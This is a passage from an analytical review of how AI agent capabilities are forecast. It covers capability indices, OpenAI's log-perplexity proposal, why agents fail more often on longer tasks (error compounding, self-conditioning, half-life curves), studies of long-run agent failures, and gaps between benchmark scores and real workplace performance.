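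The 90% figures in this literature therefore don't show that AI systems have smooth capability profiles. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation among models that have taken the same benchmarks, but the complete sets of scores they could find were small, and one covered only 6 models on 13 benchmarks.

Jaggedness can show up in these models in two ways. If every AI system finds a task much harder than people do, the task gets a high difficulty, D. The equation may then fit perfectly, but the shared weakness won't be visible in the ability score, C. A weakness specific to one system appears as an error in the prediction for that system.

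Some of these errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, in which models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed much the same data and found a second factor that he named "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. Developers evidently choose to train for different things.

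Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second factor looks similar. It has coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other, and four of the five models nearest the coding end are Claude models. But those four Claude models are all older, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1, and the benchmarks at the opposite end include two mathematics contests from 2026, so the factor may partly separate old models and tests from new ones.

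Epoch AI measures such differences by calculating separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. At 14 points a year, this 5-point difference equals about four months of progress. In the earlier example, a model 5 points weaker in the relevant field than in general would score 35% after a year instead of 48%.

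Such a lead may not last, because a developer can remove a weakness in a single release by training for it. The separate scores also don't show whether one field is improving faster than another, because Epoch AI's method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Like the jaggedness index, the general score depends on how finely someone divides the benchmarks. A model that is excellent in one narrow field may have a low ECI, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. Developers may also train for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading laboratories report with ones they don't. Models did better on the reported ones by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

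The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to calculate its cybersecurity score. When a field has no tests yet, a forecaster can only guess its difficulty and assume that general ability matters there as much as elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for a new kind of programming test but much weaker for nursing or management, because the evidence that scores rise together comes mostly from mathematics, coding, tool use and factual knowledge.

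### OpenAI's proposal to track log-perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that developers should track how well a model predicts text after pretraining, a general score that uses no tasks.

A language model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the values of −log p are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the log-perplexity is 1.03. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. No model can reach zero on real text, because an unknown share of it is unpredictable.

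OpenAI uses code from its internal codebase that it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki links particular values to particular abilities. The middle column shows the typical probability (geometric mean) of the correct token for each value, assuming natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|
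| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to exceed certain limits, based on log-perplexity and other measures, until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. Log-perplexity is useful for this because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what to test the model for.

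A general capability score is much less useful for predicting which particular abilities a model will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied to the proposal that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where", according to Mowshowitz's review of it. Pachocki agrees that nobody could have known in advance. He matched the abilities to the scores after seeing both, and with only a handful of models, almost any measure that improved over the same years would have produced a similar table. Mowshowitz also doubts that lower log-perplexity necessarily caused the leap in mathematics, since nearly everything about these models was improving.

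The measure also leaves out post-training. On OpenAI's own chart, according to Mowshowitz, log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over much of that period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, METR's time horizon grew about sixtyfold, so someone tracking only log-perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki lists this weakness himself, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity.

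Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with −log p values that add up to 90. The log-perplexity is 0.9 for the model whose tokenizer divides the text into 100 tokens and 1.0 for the one whose tokenizer divides it into 90. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the chart is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

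Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could make this comparison only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that laboratories might switch to bits per byte, which divides the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. They would still need to agree on which text to use. Google DeepMind researchers have also said that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

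With the ECI, a forecaster can calculate an expected score for a particular benchmark and later compare it with the actual score. Pachocki's post has no equivalent of the ECI's S-shaped curve for converting a log-perplexity of 0.69 into a success rate on a task. He expects important new abilities at that level but writes that he doesn't know what they will be, and a prediction that names no ability is hard to prove wrong. OpenAI could make it testable by listing, before training such a model, which tasks it expects the model to do and which it expects the model to fail.

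## Why does success fall as tasks grow longer?

A general score can help predict whether an agent will finish a task, and METR's curve shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, but neither explains why an agent that is good at ten-minute jobs fails at so many ten-hour ones. The simplest explanation is that a longer task offers more chances to go wrong. If a single mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time.

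### How far small errors reach

Let p be the chance of getting one step right. If that chance stays the same whatever happened before, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to the success rate s that the job requires, and taking logarithms, gives the number of steps an agent can manage:

n = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall | Steps at 90% overall | Steps at 99% overall |
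|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | none |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When p, the success rate on each step, is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with the same overall chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that progress can therefore seem to be running out on a benchmark of short questions while the length of task agents can complete keeps doubling. Suppose agents can manage one step at a 50% success rate today, and the number of steps they can manage at that rate doubles every year. Over five years, their accuracy on a single step will rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%, so the yearly gain will shrink from 21 points to 2.

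The same arithmetic has also been used to argue for pessimism. In a 2023 talk that Sinha and colleagues cite, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made similar assumptions on a slide where he called language models that write one token at a time "doomed". Both arguments assume that accuracy stays constant and that an agent never repairs a mistake.

### Errors that breed errors

To test the first assumption, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

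All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy evidently fell as the runs went on, whereas people usually get better at a repetitive job with practice.

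A model's accuracy might fall during a long task because the conversation grows longer or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measuring its accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct record, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. They call this effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a transcript full of mistakes probably continues with another one. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost little accuracy as the record grew longer, but they still lost accuracy when it contained errors.

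Earlier mistakes did not lower the accuracy of models that reason at length before answering. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Deleting older turns from the conversation history helped the other models, while telling them to check their work helped only partly.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions leading models of 2025 could do in one reply and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy was constant within a reply, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Gemini one in 540. Their accuracy per step would then differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, even though GPT-5 could do about 18 times as many additions.

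Keeping a running total is an artificial task, since a wrong sum stays wrong and a spreadsheet could do the work without error. The researchers consider doing well on it necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also found self-conditioning on three more realistic agent benchmarks, so the effect is probably not limited to mental arithmetic.

### A half-life for agents

Most real tasks have no agreed number of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with human working time. He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute's worth of work, which gives

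P = 0.5^(t/h)

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, and this is why being able to do a day's work doesn't make it able to do two.

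Ord's formula converts the time horizon at one success rate into the horizon at another. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 of the 50% horizon, or about a third, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. METR's logistic curve, with its usual slope of 0.6, gives about a fifth for the 80% horizon and 1/200 for the 99% horizon. Ord compared the two by eye on METR's data and found they fitted about equally well. He preferred his own because it is simpler, with one number to estimate per agent instead of two.

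He also noticed that people's results did not fit a constant risk of failure. In METR's tests, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under that pattern they would have a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

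P = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The risk is constant if k is 1, rises with time if k is above 1, as in a part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and a value of 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his constant-risk model was probably wrong.

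The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours. It uses round values for the slope and k, so the figures show the curves' shapes rather than any particular model's performance.

| Success rate required | Constant risk | Logistic (slope 0.6) | Weibull (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77 minutes | 48 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 19 minutes | 10 minutes |
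| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 71 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 99.9% | 21 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

On a 16-hour task, the same agent would have a 6% chance of success under constant risk, 23% under the logistic curve and 20% under the Weibull curve. Ord's original model, which assumed constant risk, therefore underestimated success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and overestimated it on shorter ones.

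Choosing between the other two curves is harder. The Weibull curve fitted seven models better and the logistic fitted seven others better, though the logistic did slightly better overall. The two are almost identical between success rates of 20% and 80%. At 99%, according to Ord, the fitted Weibull curves give a horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic ones. He leans towards the Weibull as more plausible in principle, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

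### Does the risk really fall during a task?

A value of k below 1 suggests that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton finds this reassuring because it would mean that agents overcome problems as they work. But METR's curves come from comparing success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones, and do not track when an agent fails during a task.

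Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. In the first hour, 27% of attempts fail. By the fifth hour, nearly all the remaining attempts are on the easier tasks, and only 7% of remaining attempts fail during that hour. The hourly risk of failure has fallen by almost three quarters across the mixture, although it stayed constant for each task.

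This is probably a large part of the explanation. It fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs of a task usually end the same way, which would not happen if failures came from random slips at any minute. The gap between people and AI systems may have a similar cause, because METR's human curve combines people of different ability while each AI curve describes one model.

If the gap is real, agents would fail at long projects much more often than people with the same 50% horizon. On a task 16 times as long as that horizon, a person with Hamilton's k of 0.37 would succeed 14% of the time, while an agent with a k of 0.6 would succeed 3% of the time. Hamilton also found that k hardly changed from older models to newer ones, even though their horizons grew enormously. Developers seem to have lowered the risk of failure at every length without making agents' success rates fall as gradually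 with task length as people's do.

### Work that has to be right almost every time

A company that wants an agent to pay invoices unattended cares about the 99% row of the table, or one below it. If the risk is constant and all of an agent's horizons double every four months, its 99% horizon reaches any given length about two years after its 50% horizon does. The delay is about two and a half years on the logistic curve and nearly three and a half on the Weibull curve. These estimates assume the curves keep their shape, and a small change in k would move the date by months.

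All three curves also assume that errors disappear as tasks become very short, which is questionable. An agent that misreads one request in fifty, however brief, has no 99% horizon, because its success rate never exceeds 98%. Hamilton thinks real systems do have a minimum rate of random error like this. Detecting it would take many easy tasks. He estimates that distinguishing between the curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's January suite had 228.

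Even 80% horizons are less certain than they look. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, put the newest model's 80% horizon at about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. In the comments, a statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar model gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis erred by mixing tasks that people had timed with tasks whose length someone had estimated. He recalled that only about 60% of such estimates were within a factor of three of the real times. By comparison, the fitting mistake that METR corrected in March lowered recent 50% horizons by at most 20%, according to METR (2026).

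Buyers are safer ignoring the conversion and testing the agent on several hundred examples of the actual job. Forecasters can't test future agents this way, so their estimates of when agents will reach 99% reliability on day-long tasks should carry an uncertainty of years.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The arithmetic at the start of this section assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. If an agent notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its effective accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, and it completes ten times as many steps, on average, before a mistake goes unrepaired.

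Checking at intervals also helps. Suppose an agent divides 100 steps into ten blocks, a test catches any faulty block, and the agent may redo each block once. With 99% accuracy per step, the agent finishes the whole job 91% of the time instead of 37%, for about 10% more work. If the test catches only four in five faulty blocks, the success rate drops to 77%. These figures favor the agent because they assume that a second try is independent of the first, but they show why a good test can matter more than a slightly better model.

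Some tasks avoid the problem because their parts don't depend on each other. An agent that translates 100 product labels with 99% accuracy gets 99 right on average. Its 37% chance of a flawless batch matters only if one bad label spoils the rest. METR (2026) describes time horizons as amounts of serial labour, so they exclude this kind of work.

### Where long runs break down

Knowing which mistakes agents make would help show whether completing longer tasks requires better models, better software around them, or both. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built the HORIZON benchmark to identify these mistakes. They started with ordinary tasks in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot). They then lengthened each task in a controlled way, either by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. They measured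 a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so wasted actions, such as repeatedly clicking a button that didn't work, did not count.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did fairly well as tasks grew longer, up to a certain length, beyond which they failed almost completely. They reached that point after very little lengthening on website tasks, and later on operating system and database tasks. If the only cause were the chance of error compounding with each step, success would fall more gradually. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that reliably moves one coloured cube but fails completely when a task needs three moves in a row. If it succeeded 95% of the time on one move, compounding alone would still let it complete three moves about 86% of the time.

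An AI judge then sorted the failures from more than 3,100 runs into seven types. In 72.5% of failures, the problem arose while the agent was working: it missed a change in its surroundings, misunderstood the instructions, planned badly, or built on its own earlier errors. The rest were lost information, forgotten constraints and false assumptions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent's design.

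The split between 72.5% and 27.5% deserves less weight than the examples, because a single run can show several types of failure at once and a false assumption can be hard to tell from a bad plan. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures reached an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge's agreement with one of the experts was 0.84.

An early slip can do more harm than a late one. In one database task, an agent built an intermediate table without filtering out deleted records. Every later analysis used that table, so every total was too high. Another agent slipped late in a shopping task. It correctly filtered for new products, browsed for a long time and then put a refurbished one in the basket.

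A model can forget in this way without running short of memory. In the shopping case, it ignored a restriction that was still in the text it was reading. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three things that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can read at once, and whether a system keeps information from one session to the next. An agent can do a long task with a short context if its software summarises well, and a model with a huge context may have no lasting memory.

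Wang and colleagues conclude that better models alone are unlikely to fix these failures, and that agents need explicit ways to check plans and revisit constraints. Their evidence is limited because both models they tested date from 2025, and much better ones have appeared since. But these types of failure have persisted, as the forgotten constraints in OSWorld 2.0 showed.

The differences between settings make it hard to use one curve for all of them. If web tasks break down after a few extra steps and database tasks after many, tasks that take a human an hour will carry a very different risk of failure in each setting. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

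### A simulated year in business

Most of these tests count a run as a success or a failure, but in business a mistake usually costs money without ending the project. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models each run a simulated startup for a year, three times. The company began with $200,000 and eight employees. The model chose contracts, assigned staff and met a payroll that grew with every completed job. About a third of the clients offered well-paid work that at least tripled in size once the model accepted it, making the deadline nearly impossible to meet. The model could see only its last 20 turns and whatever it had written in a notebook.

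Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 with more than $1 million. Two more models made a profit. The other seven finished below their starting capital on average, and several went bankrupt.

Errors didn't multiply here as they do in a running total. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 12 trap contracts in a typical run and failed all of them, but still nearly doubled its money. Opus once took work from a client on its own blacklist and failed nine legitimate jobs in the second half of the same year, yet finished with $750,000. Good decisions also compounded, because a client's trust reduced the work each job required by up to half. The successful models concentrated on one or two clients early and were ahead after about 60 simulated days.

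He and colleagues found that use of the notebook was the best predictor of success. Opus rewrote its notes about 34 times per run, recording which clients had failed it and how long jobs really took. With only 12 models, this may just mean that better models also take better notes, and taking notes was not enough to succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its notebook more often per turn than GLM-5 did, but went bankrupt in two of its three runs. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote down a correct formula for whether a job was feasible and a rule to do one task at a time, but on the next turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month of cash left, but six days before the money ran out, it took a contract from a client with whom it had never succeeded.

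Showing the models more of their own history helped only up to a point. He and colleagues tested four models with history windows of 20, 30, 40 and 50 turns. Three did best at 30 turns and GPT-5.4 did best at 20, and all four got worse with longer windows. In these runs, the models often had trouble acting on a rule rather than remembering it, which a longer memory would not fix.

### What more computation buys

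A developer can use extra computing power for longer reasoning, for several attempts in parallel, or for letting one attempt run for more hours. In the running-total experiments, longer reasoning helped by far the most. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could chain at most a handful of additions, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. Majority voting among parallel answers helped very little.

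Spending more on a stronger model doesn't guarantee better results either. In YC-Bench, a run with Opus cost $86 on average and a run with GLM-5 cost less than $8, but they earned almost the same profit. A run with Sonnet cost $18 and usually ended in bankruptcy.

The study by Zheng and colleagues shows how extra hours of work affect an agent's score. Its tasks, from the AutoLab and EdgeBench benchmarks, include speeding up code for graphics chips, training models and writing formal proofs. The agent receives feedback as it works, and its score is the best result it has verified so far. A failed experiment wastes time but doesn't lower the score, so extending a run can't make the final result worse.

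Using more of their budget helps agents less and less. In the first interval that Zheng and colleagues measured, 83% of models improved on a typical task, compared with 48% in the last. The average score rose 6.6 points, from 38.3 at the end of the first interval to 44.9 at the end of the last, by which point the agents had used two and a half to three times as much of their budget.

Their statistical model expresses this as a power law. If q is the score as a fraction of the maximum, then

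q / (1 − q) = A × time^κ

where A reflects how well the agent starts and κ how much it gains from continuing. Each doubling of the time multiplies the left-hand side, the odds, by 2^κ. The average scores imply that a doubling raises the odds by about a fifth. At that rate, getting from 45% to 80% would take eight or nine more doublings, which is several hundred times the original running time. This is a crude calculation, since the ten categories of task grew at different rates and nobody has run the agents for that long. But an agent that is stuck at a mediocre score after 12 hours will probably need a better model or a new idea, and another day is unlikely to be enough.

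Models also differ in when they make their progress. On AutoLab's system-optimisation tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had each made at least 91% of their gains after using 60% of the budget, while GLM 5.2 had made 71.5%. Stopping all the models at that point would have missed more of GLM's gains than of the others', so a ranking of agents on long tasks can depend on when the test ends.

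Because so many late hours bring no improvement, Zheng and colleagues devised a rule for stopping runs early. At each checkpoint, the rule estimates how much the agent would gain in the next interval and in all the remaining time, and it lets the run continue if either gain is worth the time required. It considers both because some agents make no progress for hours and then improve. In recorded runs, the rule saved 32.8% of the time on AutoLab while lowering final scores by 2.4%, and saved 30.9% on EdgeBench while lowering them by 3.3%. Cutting every AutoLab run short by 30% would have lowered scores by about 10%. The researchers have not tested the rule on live agents and have not yet released the AutoLab recordings that would let others check it.

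## How much of a benchmark result carries over to real work?

In almost all of these tests, the agent receives complete instructions and a program checks whether it succeeded, which is seldom the case in real jobs. To use benchmark scores to predict performance at work, a forecaster has to estimate how much of a score carries over and whether that share will stay the same as the systems improve.

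### What a benchmark leaves out

Automatic scoring makes current systems look better than they are, because a program checks only what someone thought to include. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable, or repeat a function the project already has. Automatic scoring may also make progress look faster than it is, since, as METR points out, anything a program can grade can also be used for training. To write automatically graded tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI laboratories do.

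Complete instructions in benchmarks also make projections too optimistic. Lee writes that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. An agent can fail such a job by solving the wrong problem, which is much less likely when the task is fully specified.

Benchmark agents work without colleagues, which can make projections from their scores too optimistic or too pessimistic. The scores overstate how well an agent would do in jobs that consist largely of dealing with other people. But colleagues can also answer questions and catch mistakes, so a projection for closely supervised work could be too pessimistic.

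A mistake at work may lose a customer, which is more serious than a failed benchmark run. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of automation. Even if an agent needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Agents will therefore reach 50% success well before employers can hand the work over to them.

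Benchmarks also require little background knowledge. Ho asks why people still write their own emails when AI can produce a plausible one in seconds. He looked through emails he had received and found that an AI usually lacked information it needed to reply, such as his preferences or what two people had said in an earlier conversation. Supplying all of this information might mean recording people's conversations at work.

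The people METR times know as little about the project as the agents do, so the timings don't capture the advantage experienced staff have. On a handful of issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. METR's time horizons could be too long by a similar factor when measured against experienced staff, although an agent with the right documents would make up some of the difference.

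METR tried to capture several of these differences at once by counting how many of 16 "messy" features each task had, such as an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks.

### Naam's comparison

In a November 2026 article, Naam compares AI agents' time horizons on benchmarks with their horizons on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam, a futurist and novelist, had already expressed scepticism about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimates the benchmark horizons by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons. For the same model at 80% success, he finds that the benchmark horizon is 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon on Google's.

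His article also gives larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, based on the best ECI level of September 1, which he converts into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that horizon by the ratios gives internal horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the matched comparison uses the same internal horizons, the matched models have benchmark horizons of six to seven hours. In that case, about a factor of four in the larger ratios comes from comparing a company's daily work with the benchmark horizon of a stronger model than its staff were using.

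The 26.7-hour figure is also a long extrapolation. On METR's usual curve, it corresponds to a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, but the longest tasks in METR's earlier suite took about 30 hours, so the matched ratios are more reliable.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. In October, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Placing each group at the geometric middle of its range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and running METR's curve through the two points gives

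b = ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65) = 0.46

h = 2.8 × 2^(−0.16/0.46) = 2.2 hours

t₈₀ = 2.2 × 2^(−1.386/0.46) = 16 minutes

Here b is the steepness of the curve, h is the 50% horizon and t₈₀ is the 80% horizon. Sixteen minutes is close enough to 12 that Naam's internal figure is a fair reading of OpenAI's data.

The 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the success rate, because it is extrapolated from two groups of tasks that all take at least two hours. If the agents had finished 40% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, it would be 2 minutes, and if they had finished 30%, it would be 36 minutes. In both cases, the 50% horizon would stay between 1.8 and 2.4 hours.

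Comparing horizons at 50% success is therefore safer, and it gives a smaller gap. A benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% corresponds to about 33 hours at 50%, which is 15 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. The ratio is larger at 80% because success falls more gradually with task length in OpenAI's data than on METR's tasks, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens OpenAI's horizon by a larger factor.

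### Google's side of the ratio

Naam's source for Google is the material released with Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. These findings are consistent with Naam's figure of nine minutes but don't establish it, because they would also be consistent with a horizon of one hour or several.

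In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz welcomes the 217-page report but complains that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant. This is a reason to give Google's ratio less weight than OpenAI's, which anyone can roughly reproduce.

Some Google staff doubt that Argon's benchmark results match what it can do, especially in programming, according to *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, a Czech article in iDNES.cz that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Others at the company think it has caught up with its rivals. If developers tune some models to benchmarks more than others, two models with the same ECI could differ a good deal in usefulness, and no single conversion from ECI to real work would suit both. The difference between 33 and 41 is too small to show that this happened here.

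### Do the objections close the gap?

Naam's article responds to three criticisms. One is that the ECI may be the wrong starting point. Its units do come from a statistical model, so equal steps need not be equal gains in usefulness, and converting them into hours adds another source of error. But if the ECI rises by 14 points a year while horizons double every four months, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. A ratio of 33 is five doublings, so explaining it would take an error of roughly 24 points, which is more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A large gap also appears without the ECI. The work week reported for GPT-6 Astra, taken as a 50% horizon of 40 hours, is 18 times OpenAI's internal 2.2 hours.

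Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so data from those two companies understate what AI can do at work. This could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best ECI level from any company, but not the matched ratios, which compare each company's work with its own model's score.

Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has published less detail than OpenAI. The available evidence suggests that Anthropic's unreleased models are modestly ahead of its public ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted a METR graph of capability scores for Anthropic's models. Two of the unnamed models on it scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models from the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the graph's pace. dprkay also thinks the graph is consistent with a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by faster growth.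 Anthropic could be pulling ahead on benchmarks, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that carries over to its daily work.

The third criticism, that some of the real tasks were impossible, is stronger. A researcher may ask an agent to make a method work when the method is wrong, or to analyse data that someone has deleted. If a quarter of all jobs are like this, even a perfect agent could complete only 75% of jobs, so its 80% horizon would be zero. METR screens its tasks for such faults, so the comparison makes agents look worse at real work than they are.

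The table shows how the estimates above would change if some share of OpenAI's jobs at every length had been impossible and the analysis excluded them.

| Share of impossible jobs | OpenAI's 50% horizon | Benchmark ratio at 50% | OpenAI's 80% horizon | Benchmark ratio at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 15 | 16 minutes | 24 |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 9 | 34 minutes | 12 |
| One third | 6.2 hours | 5 | 95 minutes | 4 |

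Nobody has published the true share. One third seems high for routine jobs, and it can't be right for monitoring training runs, where agents succeeded 79% of the time. It is more plausible for attempts to build something new.

How human help is counted may matter even more. OpenAI reported in its September figures that people had stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the same was true in October, counting those successes would at least double the 35%, to 70% or more. With METR's usual slope, the 50% horizon would then be about 15 hours, and the benchmark horizon would be only about twice as long. In some of these tasks people presumably rescued the agent, and those tasks should count as failures. But some of the help must have been information that a METR task would have given the agent at the start. OpenAI has not said how much of the help was of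 each kind, and the September and November figures come from somewhat different methods, so a fair ratio of the benchmark horizon to the real-work horizon could be anywhere from about 2 to 15.

Staff choose which jobs to delegate, and that selection could make Naam's gap look narrower or wider than it is. It is a bigger problem for measuring the trend than for measuring the current level. If staff always delegated jobs that they thought had about an even chance of success, the success rate would stay near 50% however much the agents improved.

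### Studies that measure the gap directly

A cleaner test scores the same AI work twice, as METR did for code in a study released in March 2026. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

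Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. Even adjusted for this strictness, the agents' merge rate was about 24 percentage points below their automatic score.

On METR's curve, a drop from 74% to 50% shortens the horizon a little more than threefold, so better scoring alone could explain part of a fifteenfold gap, but far from all of it. The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, as a programmer normally would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

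GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including nursing and law. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human one without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the launch, equalled or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

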